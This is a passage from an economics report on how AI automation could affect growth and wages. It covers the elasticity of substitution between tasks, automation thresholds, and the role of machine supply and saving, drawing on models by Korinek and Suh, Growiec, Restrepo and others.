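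Even that understates the importance of speed. If σ were 0.61, automation at 1.7 percent a year would have added 4.3 percentage points to annual American growth since 1950, but output per unit of labour grew by only 2.3 percent a year (after the small adjustment for labour's share). Everything else that affects output per unit of labour would have had to lower it by 2 percent a year, which is hard to believe. GATE's σ fits the past much better if ChatGPT overestimated the historical automation rate by a factor of two. But then the pace required for 20 percent growth in GATE is more than eight times the historical one.

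## Is there a fixed share at which labour stops holding growth back?

In the models so far, growth depends on the pace of automation, and no particular share of tasks marks a turning point. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy with such a turning point. (The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can.) Once machines can do more than a certain share of all tasks, labour is no longer scarce. A worker then earns no more than a machine that does the same amount of work, and output rises in proportion to workers and machines added together.

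The share of work that must be automated before labour stops holding growth back isn't fixed, because it depends on how many machines there are per worker. In the simulations, growth also speeds up well before the economy reaches that share.

### Where the threshold comes from

K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, in units where one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker would. As in the derivation of the growth equation, machines can do a share β of all tasks and are spread evenly over them, while workers are spread evenly over the rest. Each automated task therefore gets K/β machines, and each other task gets L/(1 − β) workers.

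Labour is scarce as long as the human tasks get less than the automated ones. As β rises, the machines spread out over more tasks and the workers crowd into fewer, until every task gets the same amount. That happens when K/β = L/(1 − β), or

β = K/(K + L)

Suppose there are 400 machines, 100 workers and 100 tasks. If machines can do 60 of the tasks, each of those gets 6.7 machines, and each of the other 40 gets 2.5 workers. If machines can do 80, each task gets either five machines or five workers, so the threshold is 80 percent. If machines can do 90, keeping all the workers on the other ten tasks would put ten on each, so half of them move to tasks that machines can do, and every task still gets a total of five machines and workers. With 9,900 machines, or 99 per worker, the threshold is 99 percent.

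The elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't appear in the formula because it matters only when some tasks get less input than others, and at the threshold all tasks get the same amount. Below the threshold, σ has a large effect on wages, because the ratio of a worker's wage to an equivalent machine's earnings is (K/β)/(L/(1 − β)) raised to the power 1/σ. Here K/β is the input per automated task and L/(1 − β) is the input per non-automated task.

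The table gives output and that wage ratio at σ = 0.5 (the author's own arithmetic, with general technology set to 1).

| Share of all tasks machines can do | Output, 400 machines | Wage ratio | Output, 9,900 machines | Wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 7.1 | 611 | 4,356 |
| 70% | 471 | 2.9 | 1,053 | 1,800 |
| 80% | 500 | 1 | 2,152 | 613 |
| 90% | 500 | 1 | 5,500 | 121 |
| 99% | 500 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
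| 100% | 500 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

With 400 machines, automating the last 20 percent of tasks adds nothing to output, because there are no spare machines to do them. Above the threshold, the economy can grow only by adding machines or improving technology.

Wages can fall suddenly before the threshold is reached. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to fall at around 83 percent, and have lost about 85 percent of their value by the threshold, which is at 91 percent of tasks.

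### A threshold that moves away

Investment raises K, and therefore the threshold. An economy with four machines per worker and 85 percent of its tasks automated is past its threshold of 80 percent. If investment increases this to six machines per worker, the threshold rises to 86 percent and labour is scarce again.

The share of tasks left to people at the threshold is L/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. Once K is large, this share shrinks at nearly the same rate as capital per worker grows, so an economy can cross the threshold only if automation shrinks people's actual share faster than that. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for the United States, capital per worker grew by about 2.3 percent a year while machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so the country has been moving away from its threshold.

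How far away is it? The number of equivalent machines per worker isn't something statisticians measure, but the incomes of capital and labour give a rough idea. Dividing the capital term by the labour term in the output formula gives

capital's share / labour's share = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) · (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Jones and Tonetti put the share of tasks done by machines in 2023 at 81 percent, with capital receiving 42 percent of income and labour 58 percent. At σ = 0.3, these figures imply about nine machines per worker and a threshold of 90 percent. At σ = 0.5, they imply 25 machines per worker and a threshold of 96 percent. These implied values are this report's estimates, and they assume machines are equally good at every automated task. σ matters here because it affects how many machines per worker the income shares imply. Without new investment, machines would have to take over about half of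 today's human tasks to reach the lower threshold and four fifths to reach the higher one.

### When growth picks up in the simulations

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. All start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the initial threshold at 82 percent. They chose the 61 percent and the capital stock so that labour would start with about two thirds of income. They set σ at 0.5 and assume that households know what is coming when they decide how much to save.

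In the "business as usual" scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, and output grows by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. In two other scenarios, machines take over all tasks within 20 years or within 5, based on remarks by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about how soon AGI might arrive. The automated share rises by about 2 percentage points a year in the 20-year scenario and about 8 in the 5-year one.

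When full automation takes 20 years, growth settles at 18 percent a year, well short of explosive growth. The 18 percent assumes that each unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces 0.5 units of output a year. Subtracting 0.1 for wear and tear and 0.04 for households' impatience leaves 0.36, which is then divided by 2 to reflect how strongly households prefer steady consumption to rapid growth. If a unit of capital produced only 0.3 units a year, growth would settle at 8 percent, so the 18 percent is more an illustration than a forecast.

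The paper gives these long-run growth rates but not the automated share at which growth picks up. The shares in the next table, and the starting growth rates for the two full-automation cases, come from this report's approximate solution of the model, which uses the same parameters. The figures in brackets are shares of the tasks people did at the start.

| Scenario | Growth a year at the start, 61% automated | Share when growth reaches 10% a year | Share when labour stops being scarce | Long-run growth a year |
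|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 2% | never | never | 2% |
| Full automation in 20 years | 5% | 77% (41%) | 97% (93%) | 18% |
| Full automation in 5 years | 20% | at once | 89% (72%) | 18% |

With the same 61 percent of tasks automated, growth is 2, 5 or 20 percent a year, depending on the speed of automation. In the 20-year case, growth passes 10 percent a year after about eight years. It is 18 percent when machines can do 92 percent of tasks, two or three years before the economy crosses the threshold. Growth changes little at the crossing, because by then the gain from each newly automated task has shrunk to zero and growth comes from building machines.

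In the 20-year case, wages rise slightly for the first decade or so, then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about 3 years.

The fourth scenario has a burst of rapid automation followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Growth again jumps at the start, to 61 percent, because so much of the automation happens in the first few years. The economy crosses its threshold and wages collapse. But investment catches up, and around year 9 labour becomes scarce again and wages recover. In the tail, machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, so growth eventually falls back to 2 percent.

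An economy can also reach 18 percent growth without ever crossing the threshold. With these parameters, the growth equation holds until machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which gives growth of 0.09/(1 − 0.5), or 18 percent. Faster automation than that can't raise long-run growth, because the economy can't build machines any faster. But people's share of tasks has to shrink by more than 18 percent a year before labour stops being scarce. Between those two rates, wages keep rising, growth is 18 percent, and labour's share of income dwindles to nothing. (The paper's statement of this result has labour's share rising to 100 percent, but its proof implies the opposite.)

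Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee growth either. In another version of the model, a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Under business-as-usual automation, wages then peak after about 10 years and the economy crosses its threshold after 25. It crosses because investment dwindles, as extra machines are worth less and less without more of the fixed resource to go with them. Growth slows to a halt even though labour is no longer scarce.

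### Why the last essential task matters

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that people and machines become substitutes only when machines can do every essential part of the work, and that human work limits growth until then.

In his model, a task has two essential sub-tasks, and initially machines can do only the first. While machine work is scarce, people work on both sub-tasks, and an extra machine does the same job as an extra person. As machine work becomes plentiful, people move from the first sub-task to the second. From then on, people and machines are complements. Wages and labour's share of income rise, and output per worker approaches a ceiling that depends on how good people are at the second sub-task.

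If machines can also do the second sub-task, they eventually start doing it, and people and machines become substitutes again. Output then grows as fast as machine work does, even if the population is shrinking, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growiec's example is photography. Kodak automated parts of its business for decades and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram, which he treats as full automation, began with a team of 15.

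The two accounts are compatible. The early phase of Growiec's model, when machines are scarce and people work on both sub-tasks, is the same situation as Korinek and Suh's economy above its threshold. In both models, this phase ends once there are enough machines, unless automation continues. Suppose automation stops at 99 percent of tasks, with 25 machines per worker. If capital per worker then grows by 18 percent a year, it passes 99 machines per worker in a little over eight years, and human work becomes a bottleneck again.

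Automating less than 100 percent of work can therefore lift the labour bottleneck only temporarily, at least when tasks are complements and the economy keeps building machines. Growiec's version probably understates the problem because he assumes that every worker can do whatever work is left, though he concedes that some of it may be too demanding for some people.

### When machines are better at some tasks than others

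The threshold is sharp because of the simplifying assumption that machines are exactly as good as people at every task they can do. Under that assumption, once the wage falls to a machine's earnings, firms find it worth employing people on all the automated tasks at once. Real machines are far better than people at arithmetic but only slightly better, if at all, at folding laundry. As wages fell, firms would hire people back to fold laundry long before they hired them to do arithmetic.

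In Growiec's model, the single threshold splits into two when machines have a bigger advantage at one sub-task than at the other. Between the two thresholds, people and machines are complements. The gap between the thresholds depends on the ratio of machines' advantages at the two sub-tasks, raised to the power σ. If machines are 100 times worse, relative to people, at the second sub-task than at the first, machine work per person has to rise tenfold to get from one threshold to the other at σ = 0.5, and fourfold at σ = 0.3 (author's calculation). If people and machines are also imperfect substitutes within each sub-task, the jumps give way to what Growiec calls "smooth transitions".

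Korinek and Suh relax a different assumption, that any machine can do any automated task. If each task needs its own equipment, people keep doing a newly automated task until firms have built enough of that equipment. Their wages fall during this period and rise again once they have all moved to other work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) provides a more general test, in which the amount of computing power needed to replace a worker depends on the kind of work. Output still ends up as a simple sum, with each worker counted as the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing a nurse takes 50 units of computing power, a nurse adds as much to output as 50 units would. Leaving aside technological progress, output grows in the long run at the same rate as computing power.

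But in Restrepo's model, the economy reaches that point only after machines have taken over all "bottleneck" work, which has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for output to keep growing. He suggests energy production and logistics as examples. People can keep doing other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, without slowing growth. Whether labour holds growth back therefore depends on which tasks machines do, and the automated share alone could be misleading in either direction. The models earlier in the report, with σ below 1, don't allow for this distinction because every task in them is a bottleneck.

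Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if computing power is limited, the economy may never be fully automated. Some people will keep doing an essential physical task if replacing all of them would take more computing power than the economy will ever have.

The sudden fall in wages occurs in only one of Restrepo's two transitions. If computing power is the constraint, wages move smoothly, because firms automate each task only when it becomes cheap enough. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, the wages of a group of workers drop abruptly when machines learn the last task that only that group could do. Better machines may reduce this drop. *Data-Driven Automation* points out that Restrepo keeps machines' productivity at each task fixed, and that letting it rise should make labour more valuable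 relative to machines when tasks are complements. In Korinek and Suh's terms, better machines are equivalent to more machines, and raise the threshold.

Korinek's later work has no sharp threshold. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, of which he is the lead author, machines and people differ in how good they are at each task, and firms give each piece of work to whichever is cheaper. In the paper's three scenarios, by the start of 2030 AI does, or helps people do, 4, 12 and 30 percent of the work that people did in 2024, weighted by pay. GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, respectively, over the preceding year.

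In the fastest scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the average wage is still almost 10 percent higher than it would be without AI. People still do most of the work, and labour remains scarce. Growth is fast because AI spreads quickly. On the paper's adoption curves, AI's share of the work rises from about 17 to 30 percent in the final year (the author's own calculation).

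## How easily can tasks substitute for one another?

No one has measured σ across all the tasks in an economy, although almost every result so far depends on it. If 90 percent of tasks became free and workers moved to the rest, output would rise 27-fold at σ = 0.3 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5. The number is unsettled even within Charles Jones's work. His paper with Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026, 0.3 in March and 0.2 by July, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which he co-wrote, used 0.5 in September.

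The evidence puts σ below 1, probably between 0.3 and 0.7. Most of this evidence comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which is a slightly different question.

### Capital and labour

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of renting machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in relative wages raises capital per worker by about 5 percent.

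If a hotel's wages go up, it might clean rooms less often and put bigger televisions in them. It would then use more machine work and less human work, but people and machines would still do the same tasks as before. How far the hotel makes this shift depends on σ. The hotel might also automate a task by replacing the receptionist with a check-in screen. Estimates of capital-labour substitution can include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ.

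By this report's calculation, their own model implies that the gap could be large. In the model, a 1 percent rise in relative wages leads machines to take over 0.29 percent of the remaining human tasks. That cuts the need for labour by 0.29 percent and raises the need for capital by 0.40 percent. The capital figure is larger because capital earns less in total than labour, so the same spending is a larger percentage of its earnings. Automation therefore raises capital per worker by 0.69 percent, on top of the 0.3 percent that comes from σ. A study that captured the whole response would find an elasticity of about 1.

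Most careful studies estimate an elasticity much less than 1. If the model is roughly right, these estimates must reflect very little automation and should be close to σ itself. They are still upper limits on σ, but that isn't a reason to choose a σ far below them.

### Why the estimates disagree

Between 1987 and 2021, capital per unit of labour in the American private sector grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages rose by 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital (Young 2025, *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an elasticity of substitution of almost 2. But firms may have bought the machines because machines could do more, not because workers had become more expensive. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data of this kind can't separate the two explanations without further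 assumptions.

Young estimates an elasticity of about 0.5 from data on 61 industries, assuming that sudden changes in the productivity of capital, labour and materials are unrelated to one another. Young acknowledges that believing the precise figure requires "restrictive articles of faith".

He also points out that capital and labour can both have become more productive since 1987 only if the elasticity exceeds 1.38, and hardly any study finds a value that high. Lower estimates imply that at least one of them did not become more productive. Automation could explain this, because it can make capital look less productive than it is.

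*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) avoids the problem with time series by comparing American factories in places with different wages. Wages might be high in a place because its factories use better technology, so the paper uses wage differences with other causes, such as a climate that attracts workers. It finds an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory.

The elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is higher, because buyers respond too. When wages rise, prices go up most at the factories that use the most labour, and some customers switch to the others. In the simplest version of the model,

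sector elasticity = (1 − χ) · factory elasticity + χ · ε

Here χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (some use only capital and the rest only labour), and ε measures how readily buyers switch between factories. With invented values of 0.4 for the factory elasticity, 0.1 for χ and 2 for ε, the sector's elasticity is 0.56, 0.2 of which comes from buyers switching. Oberfield and Raval estimate an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing, with about a third coming from shifts between factories.

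The largest review, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), covers 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. It found strong signs of publication bias, and correcting for this lowers the average estimate from 0.9, which is close to σ = 1, to 0.5. Researchers who get a negative elasticity know that something has gone wrong and try again, but they are less likely to question an estimate that is too high by the same amount.

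Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to the studies they think are better designed, especially those that compare industries instead of countries and take account of how firms respond to the cost of capital. That lowers the figure to 0.3, with 0.6 as the top of the 95 percent confidence interval. The review reports both the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti cite from it and the 0.5 that Young cites.

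*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the US economy and found a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Both reviews reject an elasticity of 1.

A model of the whole economy needs an elasticity that includes buyers switching between firms and industries, so estimates for single factories are too low. Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 is a better guide, though it covers only manufacturing. A value of 0.3 looks cautious rather than central because it is below that range.

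### Evidence closer to tasks

The elasticity of 0.5 used in several task models has a narrow origin. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* takes it from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo and traces it back to Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), which estimated substitution between three broad groups of occupations in Danish manufacturing.

Humlum matched customs records of robot imports to records of firms and their workers, and found 454 firms that had imported robots directly. After adopting robots, firms produced 20 percent more and paid 20 percent less in total to production workers such as welders. Their total wage bill still rose by 8 percent, because they hired more technicians and engineers. Humlum then fitted a model of the firm to these responses, in which σ determines how easily one occupation's work can substitute for another's.

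This estimate is closer to a task elasticity than estimates based on total capital are, but an occupation covers many tasks. If a technician can take over part of a welder's job, the two occupations will look more substitutable than their tasks are. An estimate for a single firm also leaves out customers who switch to a different firm, which makes substitution look lower than it is. So 0.5 could be too high or too low, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* acknowledges that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

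Studies of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers are also relevant, since AI is likely to take over a lot of skilled office work before it takes over cleaning or building. Economists have usually put this elasticity well above 1. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable Than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues) examines 729 estimates and finds that the reported average of 1.9 falls to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States after correcting for publication bias and measurement problems. This too is probably an upper limit on σ, because skilled people can do some unskilled tasks.

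More recent work doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* used the shift to working from home during the pandemic to estimate how well remote tasks can replace in-person ones, and gives a range of 0.5 to 10 for the elasticity. The top of that range is hard to believe, because the pandemic showed that people could do many of the same tasks from home, as lawyers did with legal work, but not that more legal work can make up for less nursing.

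In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) study substitution between labour and AI in computer vision, using a fine-tuning experiment to estimate the costs. They argue that the elasticity of substitution depends on how much a firm would use a model, because training it for a task costs the same regardless. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training costs $100,000 and the model then checks images for 1 cent each, while a person charges $1. A firm with 100,000 images will replace its checkers if wages rise by 2 percent, but one with 50,000 will keep them even if wages rise by 50 percent. An elasticity measured at one kind of firm may therefore be useless for another, and it will change as training gets cheaper.

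### What computers show

Jones and Tonetti's other argument for a low σ is the history of computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Baumol's cost disease predicts such a fall when tasks are complements.

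But at σ = 0.3 the share should have shrunk much more. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.9 percent. If it had become a hundred times cheaper, the share would now be below 0.2 percent. The actual fall to 3.0 percent fits a σ of 0.84 in the first case and 0.92 in the second (the author's own arithmetic).

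Computers also took over more tasks, which raised their share of income while falling prices lowered it. For a share of 3.0 percent to be consistent with σ = 0.3, the new tasks must have made the share about 3.5 times larger than it would otherwise have been, or 17 times larger if computing became a hundred times cheaper. That may well have happened, but we can't confirm it from the income share, which shows only that falling prices lowered the share by more than new tasks raised it.

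The fall could also have causes unrelated to σ. Firms bought more computers than they needed during the dot-com boom, which peaked in 2000, so the 3.7 percent of a few years earlier is probably a fairer baseline. The statistics are for information processing equipment, and businesses may have moved some spending from equipment to software. Much of the growth in computing power was in phones and home computers, which aren't business capital. The statistics also date from December 2024, before much of the spending on AI data centres.

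The point about software matters most, because some evidence points the other way once software is counted. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian groups computers and communications equipment with intellectual property and finds that this combined capital is a substitute for labour, while traditional capital is a complement. The conference version uses data from nine European countries between 1996 and 2020. The evidence on robots looks similar. In *Robots and Wage Polarization*, Adachi (2024) estimates that robots replace production workers more readily than capital goods in general do, and that a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots lowers wages in American production and transport jobs by 1.2 percent.

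Neither result means that tasks are substitutes for one another. A robot that takes over welding is a close substitute for a welder, even if welding and painting remain complements. The elasticities for the machines most like AI include the largest automation response, so they are the worst ones to use for estimating σ.

### Years and decades

In the short run, a firm is mostly stuck with its equipment, its floor plan and the way it divides up jobs. Given time, it can change all three to use less of whatever is scarce. Shops once had clerks who fetched goods from behind a counter. Most shopkeepers later rearranged their shops so that customers could fetch the goods themselves, rather than installing machines to do it.

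Buyers also adjust, as in Oberfield and Raval's study of factories, and new products can avoid a scarce task altogether. A recording lets a million people hear a quartet without more violinists. Houthakker showed in 1955 that such adjustments can give an economy with the right mixture of factories an overall elasticity of 1, even if every factory must combine capital and labour in fixed proportions and so has an elasticity of zero.

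The short and long run also differ because workers can change occupations over time. Humlum estimates that robots have lowered the real wages of production workers in Danish manufacturing by 6 percent. He finds that their loss would have been five times as large if workers hadn't been able to change occupations in response.

So there is a good case for using a higher σ over 30 years than over 3, but not every long-run estimate belongs in a task model. Oberfield and Raval calculate that when technology can respond to wages, the elasticity lies between their estimate and 1. Part of that response is automation, which a task model already counts through the automation rate. Raising σ to 0.9 for this reason while also automating more tasks in the model would count the same change twice. Redesigned shops and changes in what people buy should still be included in σ.

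The right value of σ therefore depends on how fast automation happens. If machines take over 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the growth equation gives 25 percentage points of extra growth at σ = 0.6 but only 14 at σ = 0.3. The lower figure is safer because an economy automating that quickly would have little time to redesign anything. Models that combine very fast automation with a long-run σ are likely to overstate growth in the early years.

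### When one bad step ruins the product

The case for a lower σ starts from production chains. In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, the quality of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. The model is named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, though almost everything else on board worked.

If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the products work. If machines do nine of the steps perfectly, 95 percent work, or 1.6 times as many. Improving those nine steps can't raise the share any further. Multiplying the steps' success rates resembles Zeira's formula, in which σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. This example has a ceiling because a step can't go right more than 100 percent of the time.

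People can respond to automation by concentrating on the steps that are left. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by one of the economists behind the model, applies the idea to a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

Suppose a worker has six hours for three steps, the quality of each step equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the product is the three qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each step gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a free machine takes one step, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and the value is 9 times the machine's quality. A machine with a quality of 0.9 is worth using, even though it does the step less than half as well as the worker did. But a machine would need a quality of more than 1.5 to be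 worth using for the next step, because the worker now does that step better.

In a chain, each automated task changes the case for automating the others. The paper also finds that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if machines improve smoothly. A single σ can't describe this interdependence, which also means that automation could look disappointing at first and then jump.

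Chains of tasks are a convincing reason to expect σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to be near zero within one product, but a less convincing reason to expect this for the whole economy, because customers can switch to other products. Even at σ = 0, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output tenfold if all workers move to the remaining 10 percent.

### Far outside the data

In Young's data, capital per unit of labour rose by less than 80 percent in 34 years. An economy in which 90 percent of tasks are nearly free might have hundreds or thousands of times as much automated work per hour of human work. The usual formula holds σ constant across that whole range, mostly to keep the algebra manageable.

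The table for the matrix example at the start of the report, in which the amount of deciding is fixed, shows how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In all three columns, σ is 0.5 until calculating has risen tenfold. After that, it stays at 0.5 in one column, rises to 2 in another and falls to 0.1 in the third (the author's own arithmetic).

| Amount of calculating | Output if σ stays at 0.5 | Output if σ rises to 2 | Output if σ falls to 0.1 |
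|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 26 | 1.8 |

An economist with data only from the first row could estimate σ perfectly and still not know which column the economy is in. The possible errors also differ greatly in size. If σ turns out lower than expected, output is 1.8 instead of the predicted 2.0, because extra calculating was already adding almost nothing, but if σ turns out higher, output is 13 times the prediction.

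Growiec and Mućk (2015) proposed formulas in which the elasticity changes with capital per worker or with the shares of income, and fitted them to postwar US data. This approach is more flexible, but it still relies on past data to predict how the elasticity will change. Erdil and Besiroglu, who think explosive growth is about as likely as not this century, cite this kind of extrapolation as one reason not to be confident that it will happen.

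The tasks that remain at the end won't be a random sample, either. Today's estimates of σ average over everything people do, including plenty of work that customers would hardly miss. If the last tenth of tasks consists of concerts and hand-made furniture, people can spend their money on other things and σ for those tasks will be high, but it will be low if the last tenth consists of repairing power lines and caring for the sick. The historical estimates don't show which is more likely.

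## How do investment and the supply of machines change the share needed?

In the formulas for free tasks, the economy has as much machine work as it can use. If machines are scarce, an economy has to automate a larger share of its work to get the same gain, and beyond some point automating more doesn't help.

Suppose that every task starts with one unit of input, all of it from people. Machines take over a share β of the tasks and give each of them M times the input it had before. The people spread out over the other tasks, which get 1/(1 − β) units each. Output, which started at 1, becomes

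Y = [β·M^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ)]^(1/ρ)

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and this simplifies to

Y = 1/(β/M + (1 − β)²)

The term β/M reflects how scarce machine work is, and (1 − β)² reflects how scarce human work is. With unlimited machines, the first term disappears, leaving the redeployment formula. The table gives output at σ = 0.5. These figures, and the others drawn from this formula, are the author's own calculations.

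| Share of people's tasks automated | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 100 | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 11 | 100 | 10,000 |

(Where machines are very scarce, some people do more good by staying on the automated tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's economy above its threshold. The table allows for this.)

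The supply of machines and computing power matters most near full automation. At 50 percent automation, giving each automated task ten times its old input achieves most of the possible gain. The same increase produces a tenth of the maximum output at 90 percent automation and about a thousandth at 99 percent. To reach half of the maximum output, each automated task needs 2 times its old input at 50 percent automation, 90 times at 90 percent, and 9,900 times at 99 percent.

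The formula also gives the share of tasks that must be automated for a given gain in output. Doubling output requires automating 29 percent of tasks with unlimited machines, only slightly more at M = 10 (32 percent), and 50 percent at M = 2. A tenfold rise requires 68 percent with unlimited machines, 75 percent at M = 20 and 90 percent at M = 10, and is impossible at M = 8 even if machines can do every task.

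Machine supply matters less when bottlenecks are tighter, because the remaining human tasks limit how much extra machines can add to output. At σ = 0.3 and 90 percent automation, M = 100 gives a 26-fold gain, and unlimited machines give only a 27-fold gain.

### What reinvestment adds

A richer economy can afford more machines. The next table uses the American figures from earlier, with machines doing 81 percent of all tasks in 2023 and capital receiving 42 percent of income, and keeps σ at 0.5. It shows output as a multiple of its starting level after more tasks are automated, in three cases: with the existing stock of machines, with capital that has grown in proportion to output, and with unlimited machines. These are this report's calculations, and they leave out any improvement in the machines.

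| Automated share of all tasks | Today's machines | After capital catches up | Unlimited machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 10.5 | 25 |

With today's stock of machines, automation could raise output by at most about 62 percent, because the same equipment would have to cover more and more tasks. Reinvestment raises the gain at 95 percent automation from 1.6-fold to 10.5-fold, but it makes much less difference at 85 percent.

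Capital takes a long time to catch up, though. Economists usually estimate how long with the Solow model, in which a country invests a fixed fraction of its output every year while a fixed fraction of its capital wears out. Growth from investment normally fades in this model because of diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine adds less output than the one before when the number of workers is limited.

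Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, explain that a "souped-up" Solow model with innocuous-looking settings can easily produce a short-term growth explosion. Automation replaces labour with capital, which weakens or removes diminishing returns to capital, so labour no longer limits growth. They don't expect this within 10 to 15 years, but they stress that standard growth theory doesn't rule it out.

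In one such model, with numbers chosen for this report, the economy starts with capital worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year. The economy invests 24.5 percent of its output, just enough for steady growth of 2 percent. The share of tasks done by machines then rises from 81 to 95 percent over five years, and automation stops. Growth jumps to 17 percent in the first year, is still 10 percent in the fifth, and drops to 6 percent in the sixth. If the same automation takes only two years, growth is 40 percent in the first year, which counts as explosive, and 23 percent in the second, before falling to 6 percent.

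The 6 percent growth that follows the burst comes from reinvestment. After the burst, 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.93 percent, up from 0.42 percent before, so returns to capital diminish very slowly. Growth is still between 4 and 5 percent 25 years later.

A sudden burst depends on the strong assumption that AI opens up many tasks that machines can immediately do far more cheaply than workers. With these starting values, a machine can do a newly automated task for about a thirty-fifth of what the worker costs, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model the switch to a machine saves nothing at first. A large immediate saving may be realistic for drafting routine documents, but it seems less so for work that needs new equipment.

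### Who saves, and how much

The simulation above holds investment at 24.5 percent of the country's output. If the country doubled that fraction after the burst, growth in the sixth year would be about 16 percent instead of 6 percent. So the investment rate can matter as much as the share of work automated.

A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, described in EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), gives an even larger gap. In one simulation, growth reaches 11.7 percent a year when households choose how much to save, but the same path of technology gives 2.2 percent when saving stays at 23 percent, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. Households save more mainly because automation raises capital's share of income. The return on saving also jumps when automation arrives, with the model's ten-year real interest rate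 rising from 5.1 to 13.6 percent.

Korinek and Suh's simulations also rely on heavy saving, because full automation removes the labour bottleneck but doesn't make a country build machines quickly. To grow by 18 percent a year and replace the tenth of its capital that wears out annually, their fully automated economy must invest (0.18 + 0.10)/0.5, or 56 percent of its output, where 0.5 is yearly output per unit of capital. If it invested 23 percent, it would grow by only 1.5 percent a year (this report's calculation).

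*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) centres on this condition. An economy reaches what the paper calls breakaway when saving from machine income is enough to maintain the existing machines and pay for further automation. In the fully automated economy just described, maintenance alone takes 20 percent of output. In a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek describe the same process as capital that can "self-replicate" and find that it typically speeds up growth and lowers labour's share of income.

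For automation to raise investment, income from machines has to reach people who save it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, discusses a model by Benzell and colleagues in which it doesn't. In the model, automation makes wages collapse, so saving falls and the capital stock shrinks. The generation that already owns capital gains, but later generations end up poorer. Imas thinks the conditions for negative growth are probably unrealistic. Still, comparing this model with Fernández-Villaverde's shows that the same fall in labour's share can raise or lower investment, depending on who saves.

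Feedback can be much stronger when it comes from more than one source. *Data-Driven Automation* models machines that improve as they gather data. It shows that growth stays finite with either data feedback or investment alone, but with both, output becomes infinite in finite time, even if σ is not above 1. More machines produce more data, which makes further machines worth building. Machines wear out, but in this model data doesn't, so the gains accumulate.

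### Delays and rising costs

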